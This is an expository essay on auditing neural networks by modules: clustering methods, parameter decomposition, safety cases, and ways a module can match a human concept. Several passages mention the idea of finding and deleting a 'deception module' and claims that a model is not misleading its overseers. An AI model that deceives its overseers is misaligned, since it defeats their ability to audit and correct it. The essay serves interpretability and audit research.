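# Whether auditing a neural network requires its modules to match human concepts

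## Modules, audits and the question between them

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Neural networks run chatbots, image classifiers and software agents, and some governments now demand that outsiders examine the most capable ones for safety. One idea, borrowed from ordinary engineering, is to divide the network into modules, examine each one, and use the results to judge the whole. But the modules that algorithms find in trained networks often do not match any human concept. An auditor may find a module that clearly affects what the network does but have no word for it. It is an open question whether auditors can still use such a module to support a claim that the system is safe, or whether somebody must first understand it in human terms.

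### Parts of a network

A neural network is made of small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is a single number called the neuron's activation. The weights are fixed once training ends, but activations change with every input. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score per category, and the network picks the category with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors without recording what any neuron is for, so an engineer can't tell a particular neuron's purpose from this structure alone.

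A module is a part of a network that people treat as one unit because its components are more closely related to each other than to the rest of the network. This can mean either structural separation or functional specialization, which Filan (2024) distinguishes in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis.

A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak connections out of it. Filan treats neurons as points and the absolute value of the weight between two neurons as the strength of their link. Algorithms then search for places where the links are weak. The definition depends only on the weights, not on the data or how the network processes it.

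A functional module is a part of a network that does one job. Researchers usually identify that job by ablation. They switch the part off, or replace its activity with something uninformative, then run the network again and see what has changed. If a language model can no longer handle negation but does everything else as before, the part probably handled negation. A single ablation can mislead, since damage almost anywhere may hurt a hard task more than an easy one. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, therefore require what neuroscientists call a double dissociation, in which switching off part A harms task A but not task B, and switching off part B does the reverse.

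Their experiments also show that a subspace, a fixed set of mixtures of many neurons' activity, can behave as a module even where no group of neurons does. They trained small networks on 11 tasks from cognitive science, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, most neurons took part in both of these tasks. Ablating the neurons that seemed most specific to each task gave a score of 0.00 on an index of double dissociation, because the collateral damage outweighed any selective effect. The researchers then searched for a matrix *Q* that turns the activations *h* into new coordinates *z* = *Qh*, with one block of coordinates, or subspace, for each task and a third for everything else. They set one task's block to zero, converted back with the inverse of *Q*, and let the network continue. This raised the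 score to 0.47.

Saha and colleagues chose the two tasks before the search began, so their modules had human names from the outset. An algorithm that works from weights alone returns groups of neurons without names. Structurally separate modules also don't necessarily specialize in different functions. In its hand-built example, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found almost no functional specialization at a moderately high degree of structural separation. Specialization emerged only when the connections between the sub-networks were very sparse.

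### Audits, safety claims and safety cases

A safety claim states that a system will not cause a named harm under named conditions. One claim of this form is "This model will not give an amateur working instructions for a nerve agent, even after repeated attempts to get round its safeguards." "This model is safe" is too vague to count. An audit is an examination of a system, by its maker or an outsider, that tests such claims. A good audit provides assurance, which is justified confidence in the claim, based on evidence and an argument connecting that evidence to the claim.

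Some places are beginning to require audits of AI developers by law. Illinois enacted a law on July 6, 2026 requiring large developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit, in which outside experts verify companies' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information, including the internals of the models. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best of current practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper considers the upper two levels not yet feasible.

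Auditors can do much of their work without looking inside the network, by reading governance records, interviewing staff and testing the system's outputs. Modules become relevant when a claim goes beyond what was tested, such as a claim about what a model will do in situations no tester thought of.

A safety case is a document that ties claims to evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the standard definition, which begins "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument has to be sound, convincing and possible to follow. It must show that the system is safe for a specific use in a specific setting, because a system that is safe in one use may be dangerous in another. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Car makers, healthcare and high-rise building adopted them later, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind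 now include them in their safety frameworks.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine an example safety case whose top-level claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim rests on two narrower ones: that the system would give no real help to people mounting conventional cyberattacks, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Each of these needs its own argument and evidence, as does each claim beneath it, down to things somebody can check. Evidence about modules would come in near the bottom. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists seven families of evidence, including test results, expert judgement, formal proof and mechanistic evidence, which concerns how the system works inside.

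Formal proof also needs a specification, an exact statement of what a system must or must not do that the system can be checked against. "The controller never commands a turn of more than 15 degrees" is a specification, but "the controller flies sensibly" is too vague to check. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, separates specification, which defines the system's purpose, from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. If the specification is wrong, even a flawless verification gives no assurance about the harm people had in mind.

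### Why modules looked promising

Filan wanted modules because testing a network may not reveal what it will do in new settings. Two networks can behave identically on every training example and then pursue different goals in a richer environment. Foreseeing that would require understanding the computation inside them. Reading it neuron by neuron is hopeless, since large networks have as many as trillions of weights and a single neuron may connect to more than 10,000 others. And if a system has no modules, each piece makes sense only in light of a large fraction of the others. Programmers can understand one part of a program in isolation and then move on to the next, and Filan hoped that networks might allow the same. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), an early study in this line, expressed the hope that dividing networks into meaningful clusters would make their workings easier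 for engineers to interpret.

Software engineers have a more exact account of why parts help. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that the components of conventional software have defined interfaces and contracts that specify their behaviour. An engineer can check a component against its contract and then rely on it without rereading its code. Neural networks have no such contracts, so Lee and colleagues wrote one for classifiers. It requires the recombined parts to agree with the original network on nearly all inputs close to a decision boundary, where a tiny change in the input flips the answer. The parts must also differ from one another and each be appreciably smaller than the original. Without this second requirement, several copies of the whole network would pass. In their experiments, language models mostly met the contract and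 vision models frequently broke it. When a network could be decomposed this way, verifying the smaller parts took less effort than verifying the whole.

That contract places no requirements on what happens inside a part. Human categories appear only in the part's output, which is a score for a chosen set of the classifier's output classes.

In the early 2020s, AI safety researchers discussed using modularity for more than easier checking. If training produces modules that nobody designed, and if those modules carry out distinct functions, a developer might find the one responsible for deception or goal-seeking and set its weights to zero. On this view, crude tools could be enough, much as neurologists can link a brain region to a skill without knowing how the skill works. By 2022, a team that began at AI Safety Camp was studying how to measure modularity and what causes it, in a series of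 posts that CallumMcDougall (2022) collected under the title *Selection Theorems*. The plan to delete a deception module requires that one exist, but a network could be thoroughly modular and still spread what people call deception over a dozen parts, each of which also does something useful.

Early measurements of modularity gave mixed results. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found that trained image classifiers were often easier to divide into modules than copies with shuffled weights, but were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Filan's thesis found that removing a cluster of neurons hurt accuracy more than removing a random group, but the clusters did not appear to specialize in particular image categories.

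Even if a network divided cleanly into modules, an auditor would still have to combine the findings about each one. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component in isolation and treats the result as sufficient for judging the whole. Barrett and colleagues found that in a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold, 95% confidence in the overall claim required about 99.3% confidence in each. If the components are independent, this follows because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. On the same assumption, confidence in a case that rests on 100 modules, each checked to the same standard, would be roughly 50%. Examining a network part by part is therefore worthwhile only if the parts are few, or if the argument still holds when the auditor is wrong about some of them.

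### The question and three answers to it

Filan says that for modularity to help, a network's parts must operate independently enough for people to understand them in isolation, and they must carry out distinct sub-routines that people can interpret. Ordinary software usually has both properties because people wrote it. A trained network can have one without the other, and then it matters which one auditing depends on.

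A human concept here is a category that people already use and can apply to new cases, such as "negation" or "wheel". A module matches a concept to the degree that it corresponds to the concept in its membership, its activity or its effects. Attaching a description to a module does not create a match, since the description may be wrong. The question is whether evidence about a module that matches no human concept can justify more confidence in a safety claim about the system containing it.

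One view is that an audit cannot support any claim worth making unless the network's modules match human concepts. On this view, an auditor who cannot say what a module represents cannot tell which of its behaviours would be dangerous, and has no grounds for expecting it to keep behaving as it did in testing. If the modules resist human description, assurance is impossible until someone finds a better way to divide the network or a better vocabulary for describing its parts.

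The opposite answer is that a match is never necessary, as long as someone can bound or check what the module does. Suppose a network recommends a drug dose, and a proof shows that one of its modules always outputs a number between −1 and 1. If the rest of the network multiplies that number by at most 3 milligrams before adding it to the dose, the module can shift the dose by no more than 3 milligrams in either direction. That holds whether the module tracks kidney function, a quirk of the hospital's record-keeping or nothing anyone could name. Engineers who hold this view would put their effort into specifications and proofs, and treat interpretation as useful but optional.

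An intermediate view is that whether modules must match human concepts depends on the claim being audited. An auditor can check whether the dose limit holds without naming anything inside the network, because the limit refers only to numbers at the output. A claim that a model is not trying to mislead its overseers is harder to check this way, because nobody has written down which outputs count as misleading, and the same sentence can be honest in one context and deceptive in another. Anyone who holds this view has to explain how to distinguish the two kinds of claim. Every safety claim contains human concepts, since harm is itself one, so their presence alone can't be the test. The claims differ in whether those concepts are needed only to specify the system's inputs and outputs, or whether the auditor also has to find them inside the network.

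## Dividing a network by its weights, activity or effects

To examine a network module by module, an auditor first needs a partition, which divides its neurons or weights into groups. Ordinary trained networks are not designed with one, so an algorithm has to find it using the weights, the neurons' activity on a set of inputs, or the neurons' effects on the output. These approaches often produce different module boundaries. A method that uses only the weights can even produce different partitions for two networks that compute exactly the same function.

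### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering is a general algorithm for dividing linked points into groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* applies it to neurons, using the absolute value of the weight between two neurons as the strength of their link. In convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, each filter's output counts as one neuron, and the strength of a link is the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting two such neurons.

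A neuron's degree is the sum of its link strengths. Let *A* be the matrix of link strengths, and let *D* be the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm computes the normalized Laplacian, *D*⁻¹(*D* − *A*). Multiplying a list of numbers, one per neuron, by this matrix subtracts from each neuron's number the average of its neighbours' numbers, weighted by link strength.

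An eigenvector of the matrix is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that is only scaled when multiplied by the matrix. The scaling factor is called the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is close to zero, each neuron's number is close to its neighbours' average, so neurons with strong links tend to have similar numbers. The algorithm takes the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, where *k* is the number of groups the researcher wants, and uses each neuron's *k* numbers as its coordinates. A simpler algorithm, k-means, then groups the neurons. It places *k* centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

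The normalized cut measures how good the resulting division is, with lower scores being better. Each group contributes the total strength of the links that leave it, divided by the sum of its neurons' degrees, and the score is the sum of these contributions. Without dividing by the degrees, splitting off one weakly connected neuron would often give the lowest score. In the normalized cut, a lone neuron contributes 1, the worst possible value for a group, because all its links leave. The score divided by the number of groups, *k*, is the probability that a link leads out of its group, if the group is picked at random and one of its link ends is then picked with a chance proportional to the link's strength. Finding the division with the lowest score is intractable for large networks, so spectral clustering only approximates it.

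An alternative, Newman's modularity score *Q*, is the share of all link strength that falls inside groups, minus the share that would fall inside them if links were random but each neuron kept the same degree. The Louvain method searches for a high *Q* by starting with every neuron in its own group and moving neurons, one at a time, into whichever neighbouring group raises the score most. When no move helps, it treats each group as a single neuron and repeats the process. Researchers don't have to choose the number of groups in advance, but the result can depend on the order in which the method visits the neurons.

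### The same function, divided differently

Suppose a network has inputs i1 and i2, hidden neurons h1 and h2, and outputs o1 and o2. The links in two chains, i1–h1–o1 and i2–h2–o2, have weights of 1. The links between the chains, i1–h2, i2–h1, h1–o2 and h2–o1, have weights of 0.1. The degrees of the neurons in each chain add up to 4.4, and the links between the chains have a total weight of 0.4. Dividing the network into the two chains gives a normalized cut of 0.4/4.4 + 0.4/4.4 = 0.18, the lowest of any division into two groups. Spectral clustering easily finds this division. The eigenvector with eigenvalue zero gives every neuron the same number, so it can't separate them, but the eigenvector with the next smallest eigenvalue gives +1 to each neuron in one chain and −1 to each neuron in the other.

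The hidden neurons are ReLUs, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative sum into zero. Multiplying the weights into h1 by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 makes its activation ten times as large. The next layer then multiplies that activation by weights a tenth of the size, so the network's outputs stay the same for every input.

However, h1 now has links of 10 to i1, 1 to i2, 0.1 to o1 and 0.01 to o2. The division into two chains scores 1.21/21.41 + 1.21/5.21 = 0.289. Moving o1 into the other group lowers this to 1.21/21.21 + 1.21/5.41 = 0.281, which is now the lowest score for any division into two groups. Spectral clustering also moves o1. Newman's score is better for this division too, at 0.233 against 0.224 for the two chains. With a factor of 100 instead of 10, the best division also moves i2, which puts i1, i2 and h1 in one group and h2, o1 and o2 in the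 other.

So the function a network computes does not determine how an algorithm will divide its weights. If an auditor reported that o1 belongs to the same module as i1, that finding would depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

How much this matters in practice depends on the training. Ordinary training doesn't reward lopsided scaling, and a common penalty on squared weights discourages it. In the example, the rescaling raises the sum of h1's squared weights from 2.02 to about 101. The problem is more serious when training rewards clustering itself, because rescaling can then improve the score without making the network more modular. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* recognizes this in an appendix. When it trains networks with a penalty for poor clustering, it rescales every hidden neuron after each training step so that the squares of each neuron's incoming weights add up to 2.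 This correction would give both versions of the example the same weights, and so the same division. The paper uses it only with that penalty, not when measuring ordinary networks. An earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, points out that the normalized cut ignores the overall scale of the weights, but that doesn't help when the scale of a single neuron changes.

Fixing the size of the incoming weights is also only a convention. Fixing the outgoing weights instead would generally produce different links, and possibly different groups. A better solution is to use a quantity that rescaling can't affect. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does this in pruning, to decide which neurons to delete. Ranking neurons by the variance of their activations is unreliable, since rescaling can put them in almost any order. The paper multiplies that variance by the sum of the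 neuron's squared outgoing weights. Rescaling h1 raises the variance 100-fold and lowers the sum 100-fold, so the product doesn't change.

### How clustered trained networks are

The early study *Clusterability in Neural Networks* reports the normalized cut, with 12 groups, for image classifiers trained in several ways. The researchers compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. If a network scores lower than its shuffled copies, the cause must be how its weights are arranged, not just how many are large or small. In some runs they also pruned the network, deleting 90% of its weights, or trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

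| Network and training | Normalized cut | Average for shuffled copies | Runs that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, penalty on absolute weights and pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
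| Larger convolutional (VGG), small photographs, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| Same, dropout and pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Before training, the fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4. Training lowered the score a little and pruning lowered it more, but even at a score of 8.35, about 70% of the link strength in an average group leads out of it. Programmers would not call software modular if its parts were that connected to each other. The convolutional networks were less consistent, and several were harder to divide than their shuffled copies. Six large networks that other teams had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, scored below nearly all of 100 shuffled copies, but some of the margins were small, such as 4.125 against 4.185 for ResNet-50.

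The results also depended on how many groups the researchers chose. Pruned fully connected networks still mostly beat their shuffled copies with 4, 7 or 10 groups, but with 2 groups none of 40 networks did so reliably. A very low score can also be misleading. Occasionally a network trained with a penalty on squared weights scored near zero because a few small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. The researchers retrained such networks until the score was well above zero.

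Any structure seemed to come from learning. Networks that failed to learn random labels for random images scored 9.34 after pruning, compared with 9.33 for their shuffled copies. When the researchers made the task small enough to memorize, networks trained without dropout scored 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffled copies, and all ten scored better than every copy.

The researchers guessed that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they trained networks to add two digits shown side by side, a task that lets a network process each digit separately. After pruning, these networks scored 8.46, against 9.18 for shuffled copies. In a control task where both halves showed the same digit, the gap was much smaller, at 8.92 against 9.04. But networks that had to classify a mixture of digits and line patterns were no more clustered than networks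 trained on the line patterns alone. Clusters in the weights may sometimes reflect separate sub-tasks, but these experiments don't establish that they usually do.

### Grouping neurons by activity and by effects

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) built links from activity as well as from weights. They ran each network on a set of images and linked neurons by their squared Spearman correlation, which is high when two neurons rank the images in nearly the same or nearly the reverse order. Multiplying a neuron's activity by 10 doesn't change its ranking of the images, so the rescaling in the example can't alter these links. Correlations can also link neurons in distant layers, whereas weights usually connect only adjacent ones. But the partition now depends on the images, so two auditors who use different images may get different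 partitions of the same network.

Activity shows what a neuron responds to, which may differ from its effects. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared the two in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They trained 270 small networks to recognize handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Within each hidden layer, they measured how similar every pair of neurons was, then searched for the grouping with the highest *Q*.

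They used four measures of similarity between neurons. Two are upstream measures, which compare what drives the neurons. One measures whether two neurons' activities rise and fall together across inputs, and the other whether the neurons are sensitive to the same small changes in an image. The other two are downstream measures, which compare the neurons' effects. One measures whether small changes in the two neurons would push the network's outputs in similar directions, and the other whether the effect of one neuron on the network's error depends on the activity of the other. The researchers also computed a version of each measure that divides out each neuron's scale, so rescaling doesn't affect it.

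The researchers expected all of these measures to give similar groups. The upstream measures largely agreed with one another, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Dividing out the scale usually made little difference, so the disagreement doesn't come from arbitrary scaling. Much of the same pattern was already present in 500 untrained networks. The two families were only slightly further apart there, so training did little to bring them together.

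These were tiny networks on an easy task, and it isn't clear that recognizing digits has natural sub-tasks to find. Still, the result gives auditors reason to doubt that neurons with the same upstream property, such as responding to the same inputs, also work together to shape the output. If an auditor finds a group of neurons that all become active when a prompt mentions weapons, switching the group off may not remove what the network does with such prompts, because a different group may jointly shape the response.

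Lange and colleagues also found that dropout raised the modularity score *Q* more than any other training method they tried, mainly by turning neurons within a group into near-copies of each other. They suggest that this may explain why dropout also made weights more clustered in the earlier measurements. Redundant copies protect a network against losing a neuron, but they are not what an engineer means by a module, so high modularity scores need careful interpretation.

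### Splitting the weights into components

The methods described so far put each neuron in exactly one group. This doesn't suit networks in which most neurons take part in several tasks, like those that Saha and colleagues divided into subspaces. Parameter decomposition avoids the problem by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, so a single weight can belong partly to several components.

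*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, the simplest possible pieces. Each piece is the product of two vectors, *U* and *V*. It measures how much of the pattern *V* is present in the incoming activity and adds that amount of the pattern *U* to the outgoing activity. A weight matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns.

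A matrix can be split into such pieces in infinitely many ways, so the method needs further conditions. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for any one input. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the output for that input.

To find such pieces, the method trains small auxiliary networks that predict the importance *g* of each piece for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each piece by a random number between *g* and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be set anywhere between off and on. Training penalizes both high importance and any change this causes in the network's output, so a piece keeps a high *g* only if the output changes without it. The method was tested on toy networks with known mechanisms and recovered the correct components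 in all of them.

Requiring that components be removable in any combination rules out decompositions that merely memorise the training examples. One could invent a separate component for each example, tuned to give the right output on that example and marked as unimportant on all others. Using only the important component would perfectly reproduce the network's behaviour on the training examples, but the components would form a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the network works. Such a decomposition would generally fail the requirement, because leaving some of the supposedly unimportant components switched on would spoil the output.

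This condition also solves most of the rescaling problem. Someone who rescales a ReLU neuron can rescale the matching entries in every component, and every partly ablated version of the network will then compute the same function as before.

Random ablations may miss the combinations that do the most damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, which searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changes the output most. They applied this method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition allowed for 38,912 pieces and used 9,972. On average, about 205 of those mattered at each token (a word or fragment of a word).

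Many of the pieces have recognizable functions. One responds to forms of the verb "to be", another to the word "it", and others to line breaks or conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Some seem to track position, and matter only on the first few tokens of a text. Two pieces that are active almost everywhere work together to direct the model's attention to recent tokens. Removing one of them sharply reduced that attention, while removing most other pieces hardly affected it.

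The two attention pieces also do not follow the divisions in the model's design. A language model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, consist of several parallel units called heads, and researchers had usually studied these one at a time. The computation done by these two pieces is spread across several heads in the same layer, so an auditor who treated each head as a module would have split up a single mechanism.

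The researchers also edited one piece that responds to the start of an emoticon, such as a colon, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked with limited side effects, though they had picked the task because it looked easy. A conventional fine-tuning method made the same change with fewer side effects, using 947 examples.

The decomposition was far from perfect. With random ablations, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. After an adversarial search of 20 steps, its predictions drifted noticeably but did not collapse. After 320 steps, they bore little relation to the original's. So removing certain sets of pieces together wrecks the output, even though every piece was marked as unimportant on that input. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be the wrong goal, since a strong enough adversary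 can exploit faint noise from parts that normally play no role. They say they don't yet know how much robustness is enough. An auditor who wanted to ignore the "unimportant" pieces would need to know, because an attacker might look for the rare cases in which those pieces matter.

### Whether different runs find the same parts

If a network has one true set of parts, a good method should find it regardless of the random numbers it starts from. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by decomposing the same language model with different random starts. They matched each vector in one run with its closest counterpart in the other and measured each pair's cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.48 for the *U* vectors and 0.52 for the *V* vectors, compared with about 0.13 for untrained decompositions. For whole pieces, which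 need both vectors to match, the average was only 0.28. The runs agreed far more than chance would predict, but they did not find the same parts.

Transcoders did better on this test. A transcoder replaces one of the model's layers with a much wider layer that imitates it while keeping only a few units active at a time. With the usual training method, the average similarity between runs was 0.81. But the parts transcoders find depend heavily on how many units the researcher allows. When Bushnaq and colleagues made transcoders eight times larger, 57% of the units in the small version had more than one close match in the large one, which suggests that broad units had split into narrower ones. Parameter decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces whether the researchers allowed half or four times the usual number, and only 2.7% of its pieces had several matches. Part of that contrast may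 reflect how few of its pieces matched closely at all. Even so, it shows that agreement between random starts is weak evidence for a true partition, since a method can produce similar results from different starts and still produce different ones when a setting changes.

Runs agree more when the decomposition targets only chosen inputs. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only the parts of the same model that handle such inputs and left the rest undivided. Their smallest target was two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model correctly completes with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different random starts agreed strongly, especially on the *V* vectors. They also decomposed each line separately. Of the 77 pieces from the decomposition of both lines together, 69 strongly matched a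 piece from at least one of the separate runs.

This works only if the remainder is part of the training. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) had earlier decomposed the language model GPT-2-small using only two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and the other about the golfer Tiger Woods. Suppressing some of the pieces they found made the model less likely to name the right sport and had little effect on unrelated facts. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that two sentences leave most of the weights unconstrained, so the pieces can be arbitrary in ways that only show up on other text. When they ran this kind of decomposition on their two Python lines, it reproduced the model's answers, but removing any of its pieces badly disturbed the model on ordinary text.

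As a harder test of their own pieces, they used a larger model with 12 layers and swapped the *U* vectors between the pieces specific to "import numpy as" and those specific to "import pandas as", adjusting for size. The edited model completed the first line with "pd" and the second with "np", and behaved almost as before on most other text. The training had not optimized for such swaps, so their success is better evidence than agreement between runs that the pieces correspond to something in the model. The researchers also extracted 1,638 pieces that handle CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. A model made of only these pieces predicted CSS roughly as the original did and failed on every other language they tried. One piece responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

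Memorized phrases are an easy case, and even the larger model is tiny by current standards. The parts also depend on the inputs the researcher chose, and they aren't identical to those a full decomposition produces. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Networks may be easy to train partly because they have many equally good solutions, and many decompositions may likewise describe the same network equally faithfully.

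Differences between decompositions affect some audit findings more than others. If deleting a particular set of weights stops the model from completing "import numpy as", that finding holds regardless of which algorithm proposed the set. A report that the model has no component for a given task is much weaker, because another run might have found one. Redundancy weakens it further. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that when a network can do the same thing in two ways, a decomposition may reproduce its behaviour with one of them and leave the other hidden in the remainder.

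## What it means for a module to match a human concept

A module can match the concept "animal" in three ways. In a membership match, its members are the ones people would group together. In a descriptive match, people can predict when the module is active. In a causal match, the network relies on the module to handle animals. A module can match in one of these ways without the others, and each kind of match needs different evidence.

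### Membership match

Membership match compares two ways of sorting the same items. Suppose a small language network has one input neuron for each of eight words. Four words name animals (cat, horse, dogs, cows) and four name tools (hammer, saw, drills, axes). Each group has two singular and two plural words. An algorithm divides the neurons into two modules, one for the singular words and one for the plural words.

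The usual score for comparing two groupings is the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of items. Let *N* be the number of all pairs, *P* the pairs that the human grouping puts together, *Q* the pairs that the modules put together, and *T* the pairs that both put together. If someone dealt the items at random into groups of the same sizes, *T* would average *PQ*/*N*. The index, in a form equivalent to the one that Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, give, is

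(*T* − *PQ*/*N*) / ((*P* + *Q*)/2 − *PQ*/*N*)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the value the numerator would have if the groupings were identical. The score is therefore 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for groupings that agree only by chance.

Eight words make 28 pairs, so *N* is 28. Each grouping has two groups of four, and a group of four contains six pairs, so *P* and *Q* are both 12 and *PQ*/*N* is 144/28, or about 5.14. If the human grouping is animal/tool, *T* is 4, because only four pairs are together in both groupings: cat and horse, hammer and saw, dogs and cows, and drills and axes. The index is then (4 − 5.14)/(12 − 5.14) = −0.17. If the human grouping is singular/plural, *T* is 12 and the index is 1.

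An auditor who tried only animal/tool might conclude that the modules are unrelated to human categories, even though they match a different one perfectly. The negative score is not unusual. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight words for one module, 36 put two animals in each module and score −0.17. That is the lowest score possible with these group sizes, but *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size* (Chacón and Rastrojo, 2020) proves that the index can fall to −0.5 in other cases.

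*The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (Peel, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) discusses a real example from social networks, a karate club whose 34 members split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers often test clustering algorithms by whether they recover the factions. But under a standard statistical model, there are two good ways to divide the club, and the one that separates leaders from followers scores higher. If the records had named the club's officers instead of the factions, a different algorithm might have looked best. Peel and colleagues list several possible reasons for a poor match: the human categories may be irrelevant to the network's structure, they may capture a different aspect of it, the network may have no groups, or the algorithm may have failed. They say most studies assume that the algorithm failed.

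Trying many human categories creates the opposite problem, because one of them may fit by luck. There are 35 ways to split eight words into two groups of four. If an auditor tried 20 unrelated distinctions that each split the words evenly, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly would be about 44%. New cases can expose a lucky fit. If the modules really sort words by grammatical number, "geese" should join the plural module when someone adds it to the vocabulary and retrains the network.

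A high score can also hide failures in small groups. Warrens and van der Hoef examine a clustering of 336 bacterial proteins that biologists sort into eight classes. Its adjusted Rand index is 0.73, which looks good, even though it split each of the two smallest classes. The largest class supplies about two thirds of the pairs that the biologists put together, so small classes have little effect on the score. A partition of a language model could likewise score well overall while scattering the few neurons that matter for a rare but dangerous topic.

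Hidden neurons don't come with human categories, so researchers first have to assign one to each, such as the type of image that activates it most. The score then depends on those assignments being right.

### Descriptive match

A module has a descriptive match when a label predicts its activity. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat a label as a set of inputs and check whether the neuron stays inactive on any input in the set or becomes active on any input outside it. To test the label "years between 2000 and 2003", they would try "2001", but also "pizza" and "$5.75". Even this label is ambiguous, because English speakers disagree about whether "between" includes 2000 and 2003.

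A bad label can score well when a test looks for only one kind of error. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". One widely used method scores labels on ten passages, five that contain the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will contain it. The label will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, despite being wrong about "2001".

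Even a perfect descriptive match shows only that information about the concept is present. The network may not use it.

### Causal match

A module causally matches a concept only if changing the module changes how the network handles that concept and changes little else. Huang and colleagues test the first condition by swapping activations. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with "2024". They run the model on this prompt again, but replace one neuron's activation with the value it has when the prompt contains "college" instead of "2023". If that neuron carries the information that the word is a year, the model should stop giving the next year. If the answer remains "2024", the neuron may respond to years without affecting this task.

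The second part, changing little else, is just as important. In the eight-word network, the module of plural words has a perfect membership match. It also has a perfect descriptive match, since one of its neurons is active exactly when the input is plural. But the module has no specific causal match with "plural", because switching it off removes the words "dogs" and "drills" altogether, so the network can no longer tell that one is an animal and the other a tool.

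Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tested five image networks on drawings from 18 made-up classes, each combining a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. The researchers erased the direction in each network's activity that best distinguished the layouts. A simple classifier could then no longer detect the layout reliably, but it could usually still detect the shape and the edge. Yet a second classifier, which named the class, still got the layout right far more often than chance. The network's activity seemed to contain the layout in more than one form, and the erasure had removed one that the second classifier didn't need. Lovering and Pavlick caution that their erasure method may be at fault, since it removes only linear information.

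Causal tests can also produce misleading results. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a mixture of a few directions from a large set. It uses toy networks whose true features are known. A direction can point exactly at the right feature and still fail to switch on when that feature is present, so the researchers switched each direction off and compared the drop in its own feature's output with the average change in the other features' outputs. In one check, they pushed a direction the wrong way and the network's final ReLU turned the result into zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0 even though the direction did influence the output.

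A module can also match a concept causally without matching it descriptively. For example, a module might always output the same number, which only the network's negation mechanism uses. Switching the module off would break only negation, but the concept "negation" wouldn't predict when the module is active, because it is always active.

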